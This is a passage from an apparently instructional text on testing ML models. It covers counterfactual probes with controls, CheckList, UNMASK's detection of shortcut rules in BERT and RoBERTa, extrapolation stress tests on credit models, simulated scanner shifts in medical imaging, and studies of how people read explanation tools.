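Searches that adjust individual pixels in an image tend to find adversarial examples. Freiesleben's explanation is that there are vastly more possible images than training images, so the nearest image that gets a different answer is probably one on which the model is unreliable. For the tag-reading model, such a search might add faint noise over the tag instead of removing it. This would show that the model is fragile, but the developer might not realise that the tag was responsible. To test whether the model relies on the tag, she has to remove it deliberately.

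### Designing a probe

Suppose the bank has replaced its simple formula with a neural network, and attribution scores suggest that the network relies on postcodes. A sound experiment to test this has six steps.

1. Choose the feature and predict the result. Here, the developer predicts that giving northern applicants a southern postcode will lower their approval rate by more than two percentage points.
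2. Make the edit. She takes 500 northern applications and replaces each postcode with a southern one.
3. Check that nothing else relevant has changed. The other columns are identical, but she also has to ask whether the right decision is still the same. If the loan is secured on the applicant's house, the postcode may properly matter.
4. Make a control edit, which is a similar change that should have no effect. She gives the same applicants a different northern postcode.
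5. Compare each edited application with its own original, and count changes in both directions.
6. Use fresh examples. The 500 applications should not be the ones that led her to suspect the postcode.

She might get these results:

| Edit | Approved → refused | Refused → approved | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern postcode | 45 | 5 | −8.0 points |
| Different northern postcode | 6 | 4 | −0.4 points |

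The effect of moving south, beyond that of changing the postcode at all, is

effect = average change after the edit − average change after the control = −8.0 − (−0.4) = −7.6 points

McNemar's test applies because each application is compared with an edited copy of itself. For the southern postcodes, the test statistic is (45 − 5)² / 50 = 32, which would be extremely unlikely if the edit had no overall effect. The 95% confidence interval for the fall of 8.0 points is about 5.3 to 10.7 points. Comparing approval rates for real northern and southern applicants instead would not have separated the effect of the postcode from differences in income or debt.

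She should record the scores as well as the decisions. An applicant whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 is still approved, but the fall shows that the network uses the postcode. It could also change the decision if the bank later raised its threshold.

Renaming two inputs, which stopped most of Gemma's mistakes, was an experiment of this kind. A control could have renamed something else in the program to check whether any change would have had the same effect.

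### CheckList and edited datasets

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned such tests into CheckList, a routine for testing language software. The developer lists abilities the model should have, such as handling names, typing errors and negation, and tests each in up to three ways. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same, such as swapping one city for another. A directional test makes a change that should move the output only in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests don't require labelled data, because they compare two outputs from the same model.

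Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, along with two research models, BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. The table shows how often the models failed four invariance tests.

| Change to a tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
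| Different location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Different neutral word, such as "the" for "our" | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Random web link or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

All of these are failures, since none of the changes should affect the sentiment. But the neutral words can also serve as a rough control. For every model, changing a name caused no more failures than changing a neutral word, so the results do not show that the models were especially sensitive to names. Google's model failed 15.1% of the name tests, which could simply mean that it was unstable under small changes of any kind. (The comparison is rough because the tests may have used different tweets.)

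The minimum functionality tests exposed more specific faults. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial models failed at least 90% of the time and BERT 84.8%, while RoBERTa failed only 7.2%. This large difference between BERT and RoBERTa was hard to predict from their accuracy on ordinary test data, which was 92.7% and 94.8%. In a user study, language-software practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

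CheckList often builds its examples from templates, which can be repetitive. Around the same time, other researchers had people edit real examples instead. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to test examples, usually ones that alter the right answer, to see whether the model's answer changes too. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton added such edited examples to the training data, a method called counterfactually augmented data. If a film review appears in both a positive and a negative version with the same actors and plot, the model can't use the actors or plot to tell them apart.

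Training on edited examples has not always helped. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) cite Joshi and He's finding that its effectiveness depends on which changes the editors make. They also warn that edited training data can introduce artefacts of its own. They therefore use their edited examples only to measure models.

### How UNMASK finds and tests rules

UNMASK automates the process of testing text classifiers for suspected flaws. Its main test case is MNLI, a dataset in which each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had shown that models take shortcuts on this task, such as answering "follows" when the sentences share many words.

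In the first stage, the language model GPT-4o reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the example fits. For instance, one rule returns true if the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or another word from a fixed list.

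The second stage removes rules that are faulty, redundant or unrelated to the answer. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule's code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs the code if necessary. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct rules. The software then divides the examples into two parts and searches the first part for rules associated with a particular answer, correcting for the number of associations it tests. It measures the strength of each association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of that answer when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. A rule passes only if the association is significant in both parts with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best.

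So far the software has only studied the data. The third stage tests the trained model. It starts with examples where the rule points to the wrong answer, and checks whether the model gives that answer more often than it does when the rule is false. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to make the rule false while keeping the right answer the same. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For every accepted pair, the software computes

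Δp = P(associated answer | edited text) − P(associated answer | original text)

UNMASK counts a rule as used by the model if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. Its final stage uses the confirmed rules to sort the training examples into groups for a repair. One run of discovery and editing on MNLI cost less than $10.

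### Correlation in the data and use by the model

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa three times each. BERT used the same nine of the ten rules every time, and RoBERTa used the same six. The table shows six of the ten rules, and its shifts are averages over three training runs, apparently of BERT.

| Rule | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Shift in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
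| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Used | Not confirmed |
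| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, so each rule had the same odds ratio for both. Yet on the fourth rule, the same 78 edited pairs produced a clear shift in BERT and almost none in RoBERTa. This is good evidence that a correlation in the data does not determine whether a model will use it.

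The last row is weaker evidence because the rule was so rare that the test had only 27 pairs. The result looks the most striking because this rule had the highest odds ratio and failed on both models. But BERT's average shift was −7.4 points, larger than the shift for the fourth rule, which passed. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. At their stricter 1% level, about 120 pairs would be needed for an 80% chance. So we can't tell whether BERT ignores this rule or the test was too small.

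For sentiment, UNMASK found ten rules in each of two collections of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. It had enough examples to test five rules in one collection and eight in the other, and it confirmed none of them. BERT used none of the tested rules, with average shifts of less than one point. Nearly all the rules listed sentiment words, such as "superb" or "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to judge. The edits also kept the review's sentiment the same, so other words had to convey it. The result therefore shows only that BERT does not depend on a particular word such as "terrible" when the rest of the review is just as negative, and BERT may still use that word. The result comes from one training run of one model, but it shows that UNMASK does not confirm every strong correlation it finds.

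For comments that might be toxic, it confirmed all ten rules on both models. Six of the rules involved words for religious, racial or sexual identity. Removing the patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 to 67 percentage points, with the largest fall for insults such as "idiot". The edits were meant to leave toxic comments toxic, so the large fall for insults suggests that the models would miss hostility expressed without the usual words.

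Tests on a separate dataset, HANS, support the results for word overlap. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts like this one. When the hypothesis reused the premise's words but did not follow from it, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time on average. The best repair based on UNMASK's rules raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data by at most 1.2 points.

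### When an edit changes too much

A probe can mislead if the edit also changes the right answer. In UNMASK, a person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right answer the same. For the MNLI pairs, 45 of 50 had. If the right answer for the other 10% had changed from "contradicts" to "neither", and the model had correctly lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 60 points for each, those edits alone would produce an average shift of −6 points. That is twice UNMASK's threshold and close to some of the shifts in the table.

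This probably does not account for most of the results. The five doubtful cases were subtle, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reader would accept them all. RoBERTa's output also barely changed after the edits for some rules about contradiction, and we would expect an accurate model's output to change if the right answer had often changed. The shift for shared words is also too large for this to explain fully. Still, a developer who finds a small effect should measure it again using only pairs that people have checked.

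Rewriting can also change tone, length or grammar along with the suspected pattern. UNMASK compares each rewritten text only with its original, not with a control edit. The sentiment results partly make up for this, because rewriting those reviews hardly affected the model. A better control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the same sentence while keeping the suspected pattern.

By default, UNMASK removes several confirmed patterns together when they occur in the same text, so the resulting shift is the most that any one pattern could have contributed. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed patterns from the toxic comments one at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

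Correlated features cause a similar problem in tabular data. Someone who moves to another district may also pay a different rent, and someone who starts earning much more has often changed jobs. Wachter and colleagues admit that their method treats features as independent. They argue that a realistic causal model would be hard to build and is unnecessary for many purposes, such as checking whether an error in someone's records affected a decision. This defence is reasonable if the developer wants to know whether the model uses the postcode column, because she can test that by changing the column alone. To predict what would happen to an applicant who actually moved, she also has to change the rent and everything else that depends on the address.

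Some edits produce inputs that could never occur. In the law-school example, a simpler distance measure gave two students counterfactual grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Wachter and colleagues got sensible values by weighting the features, and they suggest limiting each feature to its normal range. A model's reaction to an impossible input shows that it uses the edited feature, but is weak evidence of how often it will fail in practice. For edited images, a control can show whether the model is reacting to traces of the editing. For example, a developer who erases a hospital tag should also erase a patch of the same size from another corner.

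### Consistency across close variants

Language models add a complication because they can give different answers to the same question. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 18 models answer questions that are easy for people. Its 544 questions form families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

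The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one correct answer was enough, so they were failing at tasks they were able to do. Other models were much less consistent, with scores as low as 18.6%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

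Part of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will answer four questions correctly about 89% of the time, even if all four are copies of the same question. The family score therefore measures reliability but does not show that changing the question caused the failures. To test that, a developer would ask the original question and each variant many times, then compare the failure rates. Repeating the unedited input is the simplest control when probing a language model.

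Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. This makes the exam better at separating good models from each other, but the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of easy questions. A developer who wants to know how often her product will fail can build families of variants from a random sample of her users' questions.

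## Stress tests with extreme and hypothetical inputs

A sample of current inputs contains few examples of the conditions a model might encounter in a recession or with a new scanner. To test those conditions before release, a developer usually has to create the inputs herself. She may not know the right answers for them, and some of the inputs could never occur in practice.

### Pushing one feature past the edge of the data

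For tabular models, she can start with the plot of a model's average output against one feature, known as a partial dependence plot. With N examples, the height of the curve for feature j at value v is

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

The same calculation without the averaging gives a separate curve for each person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Because the formula works for any v, the developer can extend the curve to values that nobody in the data has and look for implausible predictions.

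The results of these stress tests depend heavily on the type of model. Suppose a lender's past applicants had debts spread evenly from 0 to 50% of their yearly income, and their default rate rose steadily with debt from 2% to 22%. A linear model learns that the default rate is 2% + 0.4 × debt. A decision tree with splits at 10, 20, 30 and 40% learns the average default rate in each of the five bands.

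| Debt as a share of income | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 12% |
| 45% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 42% | 20% |
| 300% | 122% | 20% |

Within the range of the data, the two predictions never differ by more than two percentage points. Beyond it, the linear model's prediction rises past 100%, which is impossible, while the tree's stays at 20% because everyone above its last split gets the same prediction. (A logistic regression's prediction would also keep rising but would level off below 100%.) The lender can't tell from its data which model is more accurate at an input of 100%, so this is another case of underspecification. But someone who knows lending can see that a person who owes three years' income is a worse risk than the tree predicts.

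Hall (2019) ran this test on a model trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. The model added up the outputs of many decision trees to predict whether a customer would default the following month. Hall constrained it so that the predicted risk could never fall as a customer's latest payment became more overdue. He then computed the partial dependence on that payment's status, including missing values and delays longer than any in the data.

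| Status of latest payment | Average predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Missing | 16.5% |
| Paid on time | 17.5% |
| 1 month late | 26.1% |
| 2 months late | 55.7% |
| 8 months late | 55.7% |
| 10 months late | 55.7% |

The curve is flat from two months onwards. Few customers were more than two months late, so Hall treats these predictions as low-confidence and suggests a bank could pass these customers to a human case worker. The constraint stopped the curve from dipping where data were scarce. Beyond eight months, the longest delay in the data, the curve would have been flat even without it.

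The first row is more worrying. The training data contained no missing values, so the model could not learn how to handle them, yet it predicted a lower risk for customers with a blank status than for those who had paid on time. For one customer who was two months late, leaving the status blank cut the predicted risk from 59.5% to 15.1%. A faulty form could cause this error, and a fraudster could exploit it.

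Hall also concludes that the model puts too much weight on late payments, but his evidence is weaker. He marked every customer as late, kept their original outcomes, and found large errors for those who had paid the next bill. But if customers who are two months late really do default 55.7% of the time, a perfect model would make equally large errors on this test.

### Correlated features and impossible cases

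Partial dependence changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, which can create impossible inputs when features are related. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Setting everyone to "pregnant" creates pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them count as much as those for pregnant women. People often measure a feature's importance by shuffling its column and seeing how much accuracy drops, which creates the same impossible combinations.

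To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula. Five of its ten features had the same true weight, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other (0.9). A linear model ranked the features correctly. But shuffling made random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks appear to rely more on the two correlated features than on the other three, and often more than on a feature with a larger true weight.

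A simpler example with two correlated features shows why. Only the first feature affects the answer, and the data lie along a diagonal, leaving two corners of the plot empty. In those corners, each tree in the forest predicts an average taken from whichever end of the diagonal its splits happen to reach, so the forest's predictions vary with the second feature too. Shuffling moves many test points into the corners, which makes the second feature seem to matter even though it is irrelevant.

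Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced, avoid most of these impossible cases. The software divides the feature's range into narrow intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For the nₖ people whose real value lies in interval k, it moves the feature from one end of the interval to the other and averages the change in output. Then it adds up the averages:

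ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with feature j = zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j = zₖ₋₁)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains v, the inner sum runs over the people in interval k, and the constant centres the curve on zero. Each person's value moves by at most the width of one interval, so the calculation never creates a pregnant man or a low earner with a high earner's mortgage.

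Apley's test case has two closely correlated features and the true formula x₁ + x₂². Moving x₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes each person's output by (0.3 + x₂²) − (0.2 + x₂²) = 0.1, so the second feature cancels out. He fitted a tree with 100 final groups to 200 points. At x₁ = 0.2, partial dependence was much too high because it included the tree's poor predictions for people with a low x₁ and a high x₂, a combination that did not occur in the data. The ALE curve stayed close to the truth. It also takes less computation, with two model evaluations per person however many intervals there are, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve with 50 points.

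ALE is only a partial remedy. If the model's output is x₁ × x₂, the effect of x₁ depends entirely on x₂, and Apley warns against interpreting any single-feature curve on its own. A more basic limit for stress testing is that ALE avoids impossible cases by staying close to the data, so it can't show what the lender's tree does with a debt of 300%. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence for independent features and ALE for correlated ones, which is good advice for describing a model's ordinary behaviour. To test a hypothetical case, the developer still has to use inputs outside the data, and she should change related features together, since a customer who is ten months late this month was nine months late last month.

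Ranking features by importance involves a similar trade-off. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that shuffling values only among similar people reduces the extrapolation but can make correlated features look much less important than they are. They propose a measure based on ALE to avoid both problems.

### A recession made from one year of loans

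A recession changes both how many borrowers default and what their applications look like. Bueff, Cytryński and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Machine learning interpretability for a stress scenario generation in credit scoring*. They used 61,239 personal loans that the British lender Nationwide issued between June 2014 and July 2015, 6.8% of which had defaulted. They trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees on 41,711 of the loans and kept two test sets, one of 9,427 loans from the last two months and one of 10,101 from the earlier period.

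To raise the default rate, the researchers found the five loans with the most similar features to each loan and calculated the share that had defaulted, giving more similar loans more weight. They then relabelled repaid loans as defaults if this share was near 0.5. Including shares from 0.25 to 0.75 raised the default rate in the later test set to 9.4%, and widening the range to 0.06 to 0.94 raised it to 19.0%.

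On the original data, the AUC was 0.81 for logistic regression and 0.82 for the boosted trees. Both AUCs fell as the default rate rose, most at the first step, and logistic regression's fell further. Bueff and colleagues conclude that the boosted trees are more robust. But the experiment changed only the recorded outcomes, not the applications, so neither model's predictions changed. The scores fell because the researchers assumed that a recession would cause defaults among borrowers who already resembled defaulters. A real recession might instead hit one industry whose workers had always looked safe. The relabelling may also have favoured the trees, which can capture small local groups of borrowers better than logistic regression can.

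AUC also misses a failure that Bueff and colleagues describe as typical of a downturn: credit models still rank borrowers well, but the default probabilities they predict become too low. If a bank expects 6.8% of 10,000 loans to default and 20% do, it has planned for 680 defaults but gets 2,000. The AUC could be the same at either default rate, so a stress test for a lender should also compare predicted with actual default rates. Bueff and colleagues do not call their method a true stress test, because a single year of loans does not cover an economic cycle.

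### Standard changes to images

Developers usually stress-test image models by making simple changes to the whole picture, such as blurring it or altering its brightness. If black is 0 and white is 1, multiplying brightness by 1.5 brightens a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.75, and everything above about 0.67 becomes pure white. Gamma correction raises each value to a power. A power of 1.7 darkens the mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.31, while black and white stay the same.

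These tests take little work because the right answer normally stays the same, but it is hard to decide how strong the changes should be. A slight blur may not affect any model, and a heavy one may hide the disease from a radiologist too, in which case a wrong answer does not reveal a fault in the model. The right strength probably differs between kinds of change, datasets and models. Many developers blur and brighten images during training to make a model more robust, so a similar test may measure only how well the model handles changes it was trained on.

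Passing such tests is weak evidence that a model will handle real shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models' robustness to artificial changes with their robustness to natural ones, after adjusting for standard accuracy. Eight correlations between the two ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. The two highest were between standard image corruptions and small natural changes from one video frame to the next. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial changes predict natural robustness much better than others, so a developer may benefit more from choosing the changes carefully than from adding more.

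### Simulating a different scanner

According to Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, a scanner's hardware, calibration and processing software affect a medical image in ways too complex for handmade transformations to reproduce. They instead use a generator that learns the differences between scanners from real images and produces a version of a patient's X-ray as another scanner might have taken it.

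The generator works in three steps. First, it encodes the image as a set of hidden values z, which should capture the patient's anatomy, and records how far each pixel differs from what it would expect for that anatomy and scanner. Next, the developer changes the scanner label. Finally, the generator rebuilds the image with the new label and the same hidden values:

new pixel = μ(z, new scanner) + σ × ε, where ε = (old pixel − μ(z, old scanner)) / σ

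Here μ is the expected brightness and σ is the expected spread, which Roschewitz and colleagues fixed at 0.1. If the generator predicts 0.40 for the old scanner and 0.55 for the new one, a pixel that was 0.43 becomes 0.58, which is still 0.03 above the predicted value.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images from this type of generator could predict how classifiers would perform on real images from another scanner. The researchers used PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, and EMBED, an American collection of more than 290,000 mammograms. The classifiers detected pneumonia in the X-rays and sorted the mammograms into four categories of breast density. They trained three network designs, each with three random seeds.

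For the chest X-rays, they trained classifiers on images from Philips or IDC machines and tested them on images from the other manufacturer. In other experiments, they trained on one sex and tested on the other, or changed both sex and manufacturer. For mammography, they trained on one scanner and tested on three others. They matched the real test images to the original ones by diagnosis and, for the chest X-rays, by age group, so that differences in the mix of patients would not explain a change in score.

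The researchers measured how much each classifier's score changed on generated images and on real ones. For X-rays, the score was average precision, which summarises, across all cut-offs, how many of the patients a model flags are really ill. For mammography, it was AUC. The researchers compared the generator with five standard image changes: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength.

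| Shift | Correlation with real change, generated images | Correlation, best standard change | Right direction, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography, scanner | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 | 96% |

The generated images predicted the classifiers' performance better than the standard changes did. On Philips images, where the classifiers did worse, predictions from the generated images were off by 0.017 in average precision, compared with at least 0.041 for the standard changes. On IDC images, the classifiers improved, and only the generated images predicted this, although blur, one of the standard changes, had about the same average error (0.031, compared with 0.032 for the generated images).

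The mammography results were weaker. Generated images underestimated some of the drops, especially on the 2000D scanner, where their average error was 0.031 in AUC, hardly better than the 0.033 for gamma correction. On the Lorad Selenia scanner, all five standard changes gave slightly closer estimates than the generated images.

The correlation of 0.93 for chest scanners pools 18 results, nine for each scanner. If all nine classifiers got worse on Philips images and improved on IDC images, as the averages did, a test that predicted only those two directions would produce a high correlation. Stammel and colleagues also report a rank correlation, which measures how often two results come in the same order in both tests. A test that got the directions right but guessed the order within each scanner would score about 81/153, or 0.53. The reported value was 0.49. On this evidence, a developer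 can use the test to predict that a scanner will cause trouble, but probably not to predict which of several classifiers will perform best on its images.

### What the generator needs to know

The generator had learned from images from every scanner and both sexes, including the scanners and sexes used to test the classifiers, but not from the test patients' images or any diagnoses. A developer could therefore use the method when she has many unlabelled images from a new scanner, but not when the scanner is so new that no images exist. If she has the images, she should consider paying radiologists to label a few hundred so that she can test the classifier on real cases.

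Stammel and colleagues also had to assume what causes what. In their causal graph, scanner and sex each affect the image but not each other. But if a hospital uses one scanner mainly for patients too ill to stand, the generator could learn to add signs of severe illness along with that scanner's contrast and noise. The developer would then blame the scanner for a failure that the patients' condition caused. The researchers similarly warn that changing sex may also change positioning and other features that only correlate with sex in the data.

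The pooled results are not independent, because classifiers share designs, training procedures and test images. For this reason, Stammel and colleagues give no significance tests. Some of the real test sets also had few positive cases, with only 121 pneumonia cases among the 6,179 Philips images. The standard changes might also have done better at other strengths.

*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found that a general-purpose image model could add or remove artefacts to test what a medical classifier relies on, but that the synthetic images needed curation before they were useful. No radiologist assessed the images. The researchers list this as future work, and it is probably worth doing. Clinicians could guide the model to correct implausible images.

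### Choosing which extremes to try

A model with many features has too many extreme inputs to test them all. Hall's model had 23 features, and trying ten values of each in every combination would take 10²³ tests. He used SHAP scores to pick the four features with the most extreme effects, which left 10,000 combinations. He also used ICE curves to choose a customer whose prediction varied widely with payment status. Across the combinations, her predicted risk ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%.

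When Hall varied all four features together in the search, he found that even very large payments did little to reduce the predicted risk of a customer with a bad payment status. The single-feature curves had given no sign of this strong interaction between payment status and other features.

Counterfactual explanations can also narrow the search by showing where small changes can alter a decision. Bueff and colleagues measured the average distance from real loans to generated counterfactuals for different ranges of each feature. When they split one feature into two ranges, the boosted trees looked similarly stable in both, with scores of 11.1 and 13.5. With three ranges, the score for values above 15 was only 5.28, so a developer would test those values first. A high score means that a decision is hard to change, but the decision may still be wrong.

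*XMutant* (2025) automates this idea. The software uses an explanation of the model's output to find which parts of an existing input mattered most, then concentrates its changes on those parts. In more than 2,000 test cases covering sentiment analysis, handwritten digits and driver assistance, it found failures more effectively and efficiently than DeepJanus, a test generator that makes similar changes without this guidance. Methods that used gradients to alter the raw input produced only corrupted inputs.

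Explanations come from data the developer already has, so they can't be used to identify conditions missing from that data, such as a different scanner or a recession. A feature can also have a SHAP score of zero and still affect the output. So it makes sense to reserve some tests for features with low scores and for conditions that experts expect to change.

Random inputs are another safeguard, but a large number of them can be misleading. Hall generated a million random customers, but his code restarted the random number generator for every column, so a customer with a high value in one column had high values in all of them. Apart from a version with randomly deleted entries, the million tests covered a single line through the space of possible customers. None of them tested how the model treats a young customer with a high credit limit.

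### Reading failures and passes

Some of Hall's most extreme predictions were for customers who could not exist. The customer with the lowest predicted risk had made monthly payments of about 634,000 and 735,000 Taiwan dollars on a card with a limit of 40,000. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a model was never trained on such combinations and will probably not receive them in use.

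A failure on an impossible input may still help the developer find a realistic one. The developer can reduce the change step by step until the input is realistic, checking whether the failure remains. The lender's tree is wrong for a debt of 300% of income, but its prediction is already too low at 60%, and the lender may well see applicants with that much debt next year. If the failure disappears long before the input becomes plausible, a simple check that rejects impossible values or sends them to a person will usually be enough, without retraining the model.

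She also has to consider how an odd input could arise by accident or through fraud. Payment status was never missing in Hall's data, but if a software fault left it blank in one application in 10,000, a bank with a million applications a year would have 100 such cases. An applicant who discovered the fault could make these cases far more common.

A pass can be harder to interpret, because it covers only what the test changed. Suppose the developer blurs and brightens chest X-rays and runs both the tag-reading model and the lung-reading model on them. Blur hides fine detail in the lungs, so the lung-reading model might fall from 95% to 88%. The tag is still visible, so the tag-reading model would stay at 95% and score higher despite relying on a shortcut. Even if a model made no errors on 300 blurred images, that result would bound its failure rate only for blurred images from the same hospital.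 Removing the tag, as in the single-feature probes, would expose the shortcut.

Even a realistic generator could leave the tag in the image. If the tag appeared equally often on images from both scanners, changing the scanner would not require removing it, and the model that relies on the tag would pass again. The developer can guard against this by running the explanation tools on the generated images as well. If a heatmap is still bright over the tag, the test has left the suspected shortcut in place.

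## Studies of the people who use these tools

A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag will prevent a bad release only if someone notices the tag, understands what it means and acts on it. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them flawed models with explanations and asking whether they would approve the models.

### Would people approve a flawed model?

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal-recognition software. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, along with the model's answers and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings for three of the models.

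| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels. They also rejected a model whose top layer contained random numbers and one that had to classify breeds missing from its training data. But in all three cases they relied mainly on the models' answers, which were visibly wrong, and rarely on the heatmaps.

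Participants were more divided over the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal model's. Developers most need heatmaps for this kind of model, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give the right answer for every picture they look at.

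Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the model's answers because they can recognise dogs. A software engineer who can't read X-rays would not notice a wrong diagnosis, so she might pay more attention to the heatmap, but she would also find it harder to tell whether it was highlighting the right thing.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether warning people about possible shortcuts helps them judge a model. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and randomly chose which participants to warn. Participants rated normal and flawed dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. They saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, scores from the concept method TCAV, influential training images, or only the model's answers.

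| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Normal, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the explanations led participants without a warning to reject the flawed model conclusively. Among participants with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it conclusively. The warning did not help without an explanation. Warned participants who saw only the answers still gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, higher than the normal model's 3.

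The explanations had some effect. Without a warning, participants gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its answers and 3 when they saw any of the explanations. For influential training images, the lower rating looks like general caution, because the normal model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the flawed model than for the normal one.

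That gap was still one point for TCAV after the warning, because the ratings of both models fell. Judging by the medians, the warning made TCAV users stricter but no better at telling the two models apart. But medians on a five-point scale are crude and could hide a real improvement. Developers might also do better than these participants, since 99 of the 200 had limited or no familiarity with machine learning.

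### How data scientists read plots

Professional experience does not solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task for 11 others at a large technology company. Participants examined a model that used altered data from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

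Six participants had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can plot the whole model. The other five had boosted decision trees with SHAP scores. One problem imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions spike at 38.

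| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Two columns containing the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

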